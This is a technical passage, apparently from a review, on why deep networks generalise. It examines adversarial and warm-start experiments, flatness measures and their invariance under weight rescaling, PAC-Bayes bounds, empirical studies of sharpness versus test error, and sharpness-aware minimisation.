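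They also measured how far the weights moved, divided by the length of the final weight vector. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the adversarial one, so it found a fit to the correct labels close to where it began. With all three additions, the distance from the adversarial start was 12.4. Most of that distance comes from the weights shrinking, since by the triangle inequality the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones. In a network with normalisation layers, much of this shrinking need not change the output. The distance is therefore poor evidence of how different the final function is, although the test accuracy shows that the function did change.

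Liu and colleagues report training accuracy rather than training loss, and networks with perfect accuracy can still have different losses. In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) compared networks at about the same training loss. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, first with some of the labels swapped and then with the correct labels, and from each run they picked the network whose training loss was closest to 0.006. All the chosen networks had zero training error, but their test performance was worse when more of the early labels had been wrong. Starting from larger random weights, with no wrong labels, also made test performance worse.

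*The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) reports a similar result from the same kind of experiment on MNIST. Longer training on random labels led to higher test error after the switch to correct labels.

### Whether artificial starts matter

These bad solutions may be irrelevant in practice, since nobody trains a network on random labels before using it. Wu, Zhu and E found evidence for this. By adding a second set of mislabelled images to the training loss, they produced networks that fit the training data but do little better than guessing on new images. However, they never saw such networks when they trained from random starting weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 six times with each of four distributions of starting weights, and the average test accuracy was between 79% and 85% for each distribution. They conjecture that training reaches bad solutions from only a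 tiny share of starting points.

This is a good objection to the idea that ordinary training is likely to end at a solution with very high test error. But the premise covers every second-order stationary point with low training loss, however training reached it, so a single one with high test error refutes it. If the defence is that training avoids such points, then it explains low test error by how training reaches the endpoint rather than by the endpoint itself.

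Less artificial starting points can also raise test error. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a correctly labeled dataset and then on all of it, as a company might when new data arrive. With SGD, an 18-layer ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified 51.7% of held-out images correctly, compared with 56.2% for one trained on all the data from a random start. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes, the accuracies were 74.4% and 78.0%. The two procedures gave similar training accuracy. Training on half the data first lowered the test accuracy of logistic regression, which has a convex loss, by less than one percentage point.

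The gap in test error was much smaller than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but it was harder to close. Weight penalties only narrowed it, and the batch sizes and learning rates that closed it made training take about as long as starting from scratch. The successful fix was to shrink the weights from the first stage and add a little noise before continuing.

Training from an ordinary random start can still lead to high test error if there is little data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained the same architecture on different amounts of MNIST. Networks trained on 60 images had a test accuracy of 67.5%, while those trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both groups have low loss on the 60 images, but in these experiments, training on a small subset never led to the better solutions. The claim that usual training finds points with low test error therefore also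 depends on the amount of data.

### What the premise would need

One way to weaken the premise is to require low test error at most interpolating solutions instead of all of them. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove a result of this form. They assume that the labels contain no noise, that some setting of the weights gives the correct output on every possible input, and that the network is an analytic function, which allows sigmoid units but not ReLU. Let D be the number of weights and D* the dimension of the set of weights that compute the correct function. With at least

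D − D* + 1

training examples from a continuous distribution, a randomly chosen interpolating solution has zero population loss with probability one. No training algorithm enters the proof.

In the two-weight example, D is 2 and only the point (1, 0) is correct everywhere, so D* is 0 and three examples are enough. Two random examples also suffice, but one does not. In an overparameterised network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, so D* can be large and the number of examples needed can be much smaller than the number of weights.

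The assumption of noiseless labels is essential. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain that if noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on a share q of new examples, any network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data it is trained on.

Evidence is mixed on whether typical solutions have low test error. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST. It used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient-based training found solutions with higher test accuracy than a random draw from those with perfect training accuracy, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. These training sets are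 very small, so the trend may not continue with larger ones.

The answer also depends on the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, and proves that randomly drawn solutions generalise better as depth increases, but not as width increases.

The other way to repair the premise is to add a property that good solutions have and bad ones lack. Liao and colleagues found one candidate by dividing each layer's weights by their length, which leaves the predicted classes of their ReLU networks unchanged, and recomputing the loss. Across a group of three-layer networks, the rescaled test loss was almost exactly 0.836 times the rescaled training loss plus 0.377. On this line, the two losses are equal at ln 10, or 2.303, which is the loss of a network that gives all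 ten classes the same probability. Such a network has the same loss on any data, so a small gap between the losses near that point means little. But how far the training loss falls below 2.303 does predict how far the test loss falls below it. Liao and colleagues also found that test error rose roughly with the rescaled loss, though they had no proof that it must.

Many researchers propose that, among functions with equal training loss, simpler ones have lower test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions. They say they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to low test error. It is also unclear how to measure the simplicity of one function. For example, the functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but as a class they are too flexible for the classical guarantees to apply.

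The length of the weight vector separates the good point from the bad ones in the two-weight example, but it does not reliably predict test error elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs, and took the shortest weight vector that fit the MNIST training data exactly. Its length was about 220 and its test error was 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the length rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. Lengths in two different sets of features are not strictly comparable, but a general theory of test error would have to compare such models.

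## What flatness means and how it can be changed without changing the network

Flatness is the property researchers most often propose for telling good minima from bad ones. A minimum is flat if the training loss rises little when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises a lot. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights where the error stays about the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) trace the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh and colleagues also show that the usual measures of flatness can change a great deal while the network's predictions stay exactly the same.

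### Why flat minima might generalise

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that the weights at a flat minimum can be described in fewer bits because rounding them does little harm. Storing a number between −1 and 1 to the nearest 0.001 takes about 11 bits, but to the nearest 0.1 it takes only about 4.3. At most 2ᵏ networks can be described with k bits, so a smaller k makes it less likely that a bad network among them fits the training data by luck. But flatness alone does not guarantee a short description. Takeishi (2026) reports in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for every weight.

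Another common justification is to picture the population loss as the training loss shifted sideways by a small distance s. If the curvature is a, the population loss at the training minimum is ½as² above its minimum. With s = 0.1, the gap is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100.

The picture assumes that the shift is the same at flat and sharp minima, but there is little reason to expect this. If sampling instead changes the slope by a fixed amount g, the minimum moves by g/a and the extra loss is g²/(2a), which is smaller at the sharper minimum. In the standard case in statistics, where the model's probabilities are correct, g² is about a/n for n examples. The extra population loss is then 1/(2n) for each direction, and the training loss is too low by the same amount. Each curved direction therefore adds 1/n to the generalisation gap, however sharply it curves.

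### The PAC-Bayes bound

The most rigorous argument for flatness is the PAC-Bayes bound, which concerns a network with random noise in its weights. Let P be a prior, meaning a probability distribution over weights chosen without looking at the training data. Let Q be the distribution of the trained weights plus noise. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For losses between 0 and 1, the proof takes three steps:

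1. For any fixed w, the training loss f(w) is an average of n independent losses with mean F(w), so it is rarely far from F(w). More precisely, the average of exp(2n(F(w) − f(w))²) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n.
2. Since P does not depend on the training set, the same limit holds on average for weights drawn from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training set is therefore one for which the average of this exponential over P is at most 2√n/δ.
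3. For any function φ(w), the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Take φ = 2n(F − f)², and use the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[F] ≤ E_Q[f] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

The first term on the right is the average training loss under weight noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction, this is about f(w) + ½σ² tr(H) at a minimum, where tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. The second term depends on the distance from the prior. If P is a normal distribution with the same σ around some starting point w₀, then

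KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²)

More noise makes this term smaller, but it also raises the training loss, especially at a sharp minimum. With 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and weights at a distance of 10 from w₀, the second term is 0.22 when σ = 0.1. Noise of this size adds only 0.05 to the training loss at a minimum with trace 10. At a minimum with trace 1,000, σ has to fall to 0.01 to keep the added loss at 0.05, and the second term rises to 2.24. The bound is then useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

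So the bound is lower for flatter minima at a given distance from w₀, but it can be higher for a flat minimum far away than for a sharp one nearby. The bound also holds for random labels. A network that fits random labels has a high population loss, so the bound must be high too, which means the network is sensitive to noise or far from w₀.

The same two quantities arise as description lengths. Takeishi explains that the expected loss under noise is the code length needed to describe the data given the weights, and that the divergence is the code length needed to describe the weights to the precision that the noise allows.

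A related bound uses the worst loss near w instead of the average. It is the basis of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the highest loss within a small radius ρ of the current weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, give it as

F(w) ≤ max f(w + ε) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where the maximum is over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ and h is an increasing function. This limits the loss of the network itself rather than of a noisy copy. Kwon and colleagues' own version of the bound assumes that noise does not lower the population loss on average. Like the PAC-Bayes bound, it contains a term for the size of the weights as well as one for flatness.

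### Four measures of flatness

The word "flatness" covers several different measurements:

- The largest Hessian eigenvalue is the measure that Cohen and colleagues tracked at the edge of stability.
- The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and it determines how much a small amount of random noise raises the loss on average.
- The worst loss within a radius ρ is the largest value of f(w + ε) − f(w) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ. For small ρ it is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. Nitish Keskar and colleagues, whose experiments of 2017 revived interest in flatness, divided a similar quantity by 1 + f(w).
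- The volume of the low-loss region is the size of the connected set around w where the loss stays within some tolerance of f(w). This is closest to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description.

These measures can rank minima differently. Suppose one minimum has a single eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero, while another has a hundred eigenvalues of 1. The first is ten times as sharp as the second by the largest eigenvalue, but only a tenth as sharp by the trace.

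Volume is the hardest of the four to use. On a quadratic, the width of the low-loss region in a direction with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/√λ, so a single zero eigenvalue makes the volume infinite. Fan and colleagues avoid this by counting only the points that a straight line from the minimum can reach before the loss crosses a threshold. They estimate this volume from 500 random directions. But with d weights, a direction in which the line reaches a distance r contributes rᵈ to the estimate. With a million weights, a 1% longer reach multiplies the contribution by about 10⁴³²¹, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the sampled direction with the longest reach.

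### The same function at two sharpnesses

Dinh and colleagues' objection applies even to the two-weight linear network y = abx. If the network is trained to output 1 on input 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every point with ab = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function, y = x, so all these points have the same test error.

At such a point, the second derivative is b² with respect to a, a² with respect to b, and 1 for the mixed term, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0 and a² + b². The table compares two of these points.

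| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst rise in loss within radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Area where the loss is below 0.005 | infinite | infinite |

The worst loss is so high at (10, 0.1) because a step of 0.1 can set b to zero, and the network then outputs zero for every input. The area fails for a different reason, which is that both points lie in the same low-loss region. This region is a strip along the curve ab = 1, where ab is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the loss is below 0.005. The strip's area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Area therefore cannot distinguish the two points from each other or from any other minimum with positive weights.

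The same thing happens in ReLU networks because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for any positive α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer:

- any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent one whose largest eigenvalue, and hence trace, exceeds any chosen number
- rescaling can make the worst loss within a fixed radius at least as high as that of the best constant prediction
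- the low-loss region has infinite volume at every minimum where neither layer is zero.

In a deeper network, rescaling can enlarge nearly all of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues together, so ignoring the few largest does not solve the problem. If the Hessian has 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has 10,000 weights, rescaling can make at least 490,000 of them larger than any chosen number. Dinh and colleagues did not find a similar problem for a version of Keskar and colleagues' measure that searches for the worst loss only within a random subspace.

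In the two-weight network, rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot make it flatter than (1, 1), because a² + b² is at least 2ab = 2. The example refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly, but not the claim that a flat one must generalise well. Other ways of writing a network remove this limit. Weight normalisation, for example, writes a weight vector as s·v/‖v‖ and trains s and v. Doubling v leaves the network unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by four, so rescaling v can make these directions arbitrarily flat or sharp.

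The PAC-Bayes bound still holds because it allows a different amount of noise in each weight. At (10, 0.1), noise with standard deviation 10σ on a and σ/10 on b produces the same random functions as noise of σ on both weights at (1, 1). Rescaling the prior in the same way also leaves the divergence KL(Q‖P) unchanged. With a fixed prior, the two points can have different bounds, but they have the same population loss, so any bound on F at (1, 1) also applies at (10, 0.1). According to Dinh and colleagues, earlier arguments went wrong because flatness depends on how one writes the weights, whereas the divergence does not.

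Weight decay partly addresses this problem. Its penalty is proportional to a² + b², which is about 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so training with it favours the flatter point. But this only makes extreme rescalings less likely. A flatness measure used to compare networks trained with different penalties would still confound the scale of the weights with properties of the function.

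### Perturbing weights in proportion to their size

Kwon and colleagues remove the effect of scale by allowing larger weights to move further. Their adaptive sharpness is the worst rise in loss when the changes εᵢ satisfy

Σ (εᵢ/|wᵢ|)² ≤ ρ²

In the two-weight network, this changes a to a(1 + u) and b to b(1 + v), with u² + v² ≤ ρ². The product becomes ab(1 + u)(1 + v), which depends only on ab, u and v, so with ρ = 0.1 the largest rise in loss is 0.011 at both points. Kwon and colleagues prove the same invariance for every rescaling of individual units that leaves the loss unchanged. Dividing by the length of a whole layer's weights does not give this invariance, because rescaling one unit changes that length by a different factor than it changes the unit's own weights.

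This approach still depends somewhat on how the weights are written. A weight of zero could never move under this rule, so in practice Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |wᵢ|, which breaks the exact invariance. Biases, the constants a network adds to its units' inputs, need separate treatment because shifting them can also leave the function unchanged. The bound on population loss for adaptive sharpness also still contains ‖w‖², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

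Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, measure one layer at a time. They treat everything before the layer as a feature extractor φ(x), so that the network's output is g(Wφ(x)), where W holds the layer's weights. Relative flatness is

κ = Σ (wₛ·wₜ) tr(Hₛₜ)

where wₛ and wₜ are rows of W, the sum is over all pairs of rows, and Hₛₜ holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to those rows. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. For either layer of the two-weight network it equals a²b², which is 1 wherever ab = 1.

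The reason for this formula is that changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the features. For any matrix A,

(W + WA)φ(x) = W(φ(x) + Aφ(x))

A low κ therefore means that the loss changes little when each training example's features move slightly and its label stays the same. If correct labels are constant near the training examples, and those examples represent the source well, the network should do well on new examples. In Petzka and colleagues' synthetic experiment, relative flatness stopped correlating with the generalisation gap when labels were not locally constant. Without further assumptions about the data, their bound on the gap shrinks only like n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of features. With 50,000 examples, this factor is 0.21 for 10 features and 0.96 for 512.

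Relative flatness is invariant to rescaling whole layers. It is fully invariant to rescaling single units only if the features feeding into the layer are standardised first. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) adapts the measure to convolutional networks.

### When an approximation loses the invariance

For a classifier's last layer, researchers have often replaced relative flatness with a simpler upper bound. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this proxy can differ between networks that make identical predictions. If h is the feature vector of an example and p the vector of predicted probabilities, the proxy is

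‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The network computes p by applying the softmax function to Wh, which gives one score per class. Adding the same vector to every row of W raises all the scores equally, and softmax ignores this. Exact relative flatness ignores it too, but ‖W‖² does not.

In an example with two classes, one feature with h = 1, and last-layer weights of 1 and −1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the exact value and the proxy are both 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights, which makes them 11 and 9, leaves the probabilities and the exact value unchanged but raises the proxy to 42.

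How much this matters depends on how the proxy is used. In five ResNets that Opazo trained normally on CIFAR-10, the proxy was at first only 10% to 12% above its lowest value for the same predictions, and weight decay brought it closer to that value. But fixing one class's weights at zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles the proxy on average. The problem is worse when the proxy is part of the training objective, as in earlier work on whether flatness is needed for generalisation. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with the same predictions and shifted one model in each pair so that its proxy was 100 times as large. After one training step with the proxy in the objective, the predictions differed in every pair.

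Subtracting the average row from every row of W stops this particular symmetry from changing the proxy, but does not make the proxy accurate. On ten small models trained to do modular addition, the corrected proxy was still more than 100 times the exact value.

### Measures based on the Fisher information

A different approach measures distance by how much the predictions change. The Fisher information matrix G gives the rate at which the predicted probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H). At a stationary point, any smooth and invertible change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so this sharpness stays the same.

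However, G⁻¹ may not exist. Moving along the curve ab = 1 changes no prediction, so G has a zero eigenvalue there. Every continuous symmetry has this effect. In their theory, Ahmed and colleagues assume that all the eigenvalues of G are positive, which excludes the rescaling that the measure was meant to handle. In practice they use only the diagonal entries of G, plus a small constant, and acknowledge this version is only approximately invariant. Their generalisation bound cannot support the measure either, because as printed it becomes smaller as sharpness increases.

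A pseudo-inverse ignores the zero directions, but the measure then loses most of its information about curvature. If a network fits its training data exactly under the squared loss and G is computed on the training inputs, G equals H up to a constant factor, so the trace depends only on how many eigenvalues are nonzero and not on their size.

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that such a count is close to what one should want. They propose the soft rank

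Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ)

where the λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Eigenvalues much larger than λ count as 1 and much smaller ones as nearly 0. With λ = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1), and as λ goes to zero it becomes the ordinary rank, which rescaling cannot change. Under certain assumptions, the expected generalisation gap approaches the soft rank divided by n, in line with the 1/n per direction above. The main ones are that the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies and that n grows while the network stays the same size.

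Networks that fit their training data exactly are far from these conditions. Shoham and colleagues show that for overconfident models the gap also depends on the ratio of error to predicted uncertainty, which is close to zero on training data that the network has fitted but can be very large on new data. The rank itself may also be uninformative. For a network with one output, squared loss and more weights than its n training examples, the Hessian at an exact fit usually has rank n, so the rank divided by n is 1 for both true and random labels.

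### Comparing functions instead of settings of the weights

Since many settings of the weights compute the same function, one could compare only the flattest version of each function. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) finds these versions for networks with one weight per layer. In the two-weight case, suppose the training example is x = 1 with label c, where c is positive. The minima are the points with ab = c, and the flattest is a = b = √c, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2c. This value depends only on the function y = cx. It is larger for steeper functions, so preferring a low value helps only if the correct function is not steep. In a large network, finding the flattest version of a function is also a difficult optimisation problem.

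Another option is to treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measure curvature on the space of these points, called a quotient space. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the loss is constant along a symmetry, so the ordinary Hessian has flat directions that reflect redundant weights rather than properties of the function. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian on this quotient space.

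In the two-weight network, the points with the same product c = ab become one point, and the loss becomes ½(c − 1)², with curvature 1. Rescaling the weights no longer changes the curvature, but the choice of how to measure distance between functions still does. With c³ as the coordinate instead of c, the curvature at the minimum is 1/9. Miyagawa's definition likewise requires a choice of metric on the quotient space. The theorem that connects the definition to new data also assumes the squared loss, an exact fit, and new inputs close to the training inputs.

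### Invariance is not enough

A useful flatness measure should be equal for networks that make the same predictions but differ between good and bad solutions. The linear model with two weights and one training example tests the second requirement. With weights (1, 0) its predictions are correct everywhere, while with (1, 10) it fits the training example equally well but does little better than guessing on new inputs.

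| Measure | abx at (1, 1) | abx at (10, 0.1) | Linear model at (1, 0) | Linear model at (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Fisher-based sharpness, with pseudo-inverse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft rank, λ = 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Quotient trace, in the simplest coordinates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative flatness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 |

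All of these measures except relative flatness give the linear model's two solutions the same value, because the training loss does not depend on the second weight. Different weights also give different functions in this model, so it has no symmetry to remove.

Relative flatness does distinguish the two solutions because it also accounts for changes in the features. Moving the training input from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) leaves the output unchanged at the good solution but changes it by 1 at the bad one. In this example, relative flatness is the squared length of the weight vector, which is 1 + t² at (1, t). It ranks the solutions correctly because the second input varies in new data but has no effect on the correct answer. If the second input were also zero in all new data, both solutions would be perfect, but their relative flatness would still be 1 and 101.

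## What experiments show about flatness and test error

A flatness measure that fails on a small constructed example can still predict test error in the networks that people train in practice. Some experiments train many networks and check whether the flatter ones have lower test error. A correlation found this way can mislead if some setting, such as the learning rate, affects both flatness and test error. Other experiments change the training to favour flat or sharp solutions, and their results can mislead if the change affects more than flatness.

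### Small and large batches

Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but networks trained with them often did worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. They trained each network five times at each batch size, continuing each run until the training loss stopped improving.

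The sharpness measure lets each weight w change by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). It is the largest rise in training loss found within those limits, divided by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100. The original loss was nearly zero, so a value of 925 means that tiny changes to the weights raised it to about 9.

| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
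|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT (speech), fully connected | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six cases, the large-batch solution was much sharper and had lower test accuracy. But the increase in sharpness was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Sharpness rose 167-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but only ninefold for the shallow network on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by 3 points.

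Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training with data augmentation and two other methods. These recovered some of the lost test accuracy, even though the solutions remained relatively sharp.

Batch size affects the number of updates as well as sharpness. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, a batch of 256 gives about 195 updates per epoch and a batch of 5,000 gives 10. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) studied the same problem, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes evidence that the drop in accuracy comes from having fewer updates and disappears when training compensates for this. If so, the original comparison cannot separate the effect of sharpness from that of too little training.

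### Rankings across thousands of networks

A comparison that varies only the batch size can't rule out this kind of confusion. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) therefore varied seven settings, each with three possible values, and trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination. They stopped each run when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss could have predicted the generalisation gap. They tested more than 40 measures as predictors of that gap.

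The study scored each measure by using Kendall's τ to compare its ranking of the networks with their ranking by generalisation gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of networks that the two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. The study also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting.

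Measures based on sharpness did best overall. One of them, with a τ of 0.40, divides the length of the weight vector by α, the largest perturbation size that never pushes the training error above 10%. A version that lets larger weights move further and leaves out the length had a τ of 0.48, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. The number of weights had a τ of −0.18.

The table breaks these results down by setting. The last column gives the τ of a rule that uses only the setting's value and a conventional belief about its effect, for example that higher learning rates improve generalisation.

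| Setting that varies | Sharpness | Sharpness relative to weight size | The setting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

Dropout switches off random units during training. More dropout nearly always reduced the generalisation gap, but the first sharpness measure tended to rank the networks the wrong way round. For learning rate and weight decay, sharpness predicted generalisation well, but hardly better than the setting itself did. One would expect this result if the setting affected both sharpness and generalisation with no direct link between them, or if it affected generalisation through sharpness.

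Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by measuring what sharpness adds when up to two of the settings are already known. For the least favourable choice of settings, knowing which of two networks was sharper (relative to weight size) removed 5.4% of the uncertainty about which had the larger gap. Knowing the true gaps with random errors of about two percentage points would have removed 16.4%. Sharpness therefore provides some information beyond the settings, but most of its apparent success comes from varying with them. The researchers describe their analysis as only a small step toward identifying causes.

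An average can also hide consistent failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) argue that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it is meant to cover. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, such as a depth of three layers against four, and trained ten networks for each. They discarded comparisons where the difference in generalisation was within the noise, and tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number images from Street View.

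Every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for every pair of networks. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness that scales the noise to each weight was one of the better measures on average. It did well when depth went from three to four layers but failed completely from four to five, and almost all of its failures on depth were on CIFAR-10. Width was difficult to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

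Requiring a measure to succeed in every one of so many comparisons is a very strict test, and some measures were reliable in about 90% of the comparisons on SVHN. But a measure that reverses direction when a network gains one layer can't safely be used to choose between two particular networks. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalisation measures for deep networks are fragile.

### Adaptive sharpness in transformers

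These studies used convolutional networks and small images, and some of their flatness measures change when the weights are rescaled. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness, which allows each weight to change in proportion to its size, on larger and more recent models. It compared only networks with the same architecture and training set.

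Adaptive sharpness does not change when weights are rescaled between layers, but it does depend on the classifier's confidence. For example, if a two-class classifier scores the correct class higher than the other by a single weight w, its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ). Reducing the weight by 10% raises the loss by 0.0043 at w = 5, but by only 0.00008 at w = 10. The two classifiers make the same predictions, but the more confident one looks 55 times flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured sharpness both on the ordinary outputs and on outputs rescaled to a standard spread.

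Their largest experiment with networks trained from scratch used 56 vision transformers, which learned ImageNet with different amounts of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout. With either version of the measure, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. A negative correlation means that the sharper networks tended to make fewer errors.

They also fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, to classify ImageNet, and the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Across all their experiments, sharpness did not predict generalisation well. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or hurt generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, flatter networks did consistently worse on data from a different source than the training data, which counts against the common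 intuition that a flat solution should be especially robust to a change in the data.

Their results also undermine the weaker claim that the flattest networks always generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. This claim could hold without a positive correlation between flatness and generalisation, but the flattest networks would still have to be among those that generalise best.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

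The best-known attempt to make use of flatness is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss within a radius ρ of the weights. Finding that maximum exactly would be too expensive, so Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, use an approximation for each update:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch at the current weights w.
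2. Move uphill to the point w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ on the same batch at that point.
4. Return to w and take the step w ← w − ηg′.

The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how sharpness-aware minimization can lead to a flatter minimum. Suppose the uphill move has length ρ = 0.05 and the weights are near (10, 0.1), with ab slightly above 1. The uphill move raises b to about 0.15 and ab to about 1.5, where the gradient is about (0.075, 5). With learning rate η, the step then lowers a by about 0.075η and b by about 5η, which brings ab below 1. From there, the uphill move lowers b to about 0.05, where the gradient is about (−0.025, −5). The next step therefore cancels the change in b but only a third of the change in a, so a falls overall, toward flatter minima.

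Over the two steps, a falls by about 0.05η. Repeating these steps slowly moves the weights along the curve ab = 1 toward the flattest minimum at (1, 1). Gradient descent with small steps would settle near (10, 0.1).

SAM computes two gradients per step, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary SGD up to twice as many epochs and reported SGD's better result. The table gives some of their test errors, averaged over five runs. AutoAugment changes the images more strongly than the basic flips and crops.

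| Network and augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 200 epochs, basic | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet, 1,800 epochs, AutoAugment | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| Shake-Shake, AutoAugment | 1.9% | 1.6% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |

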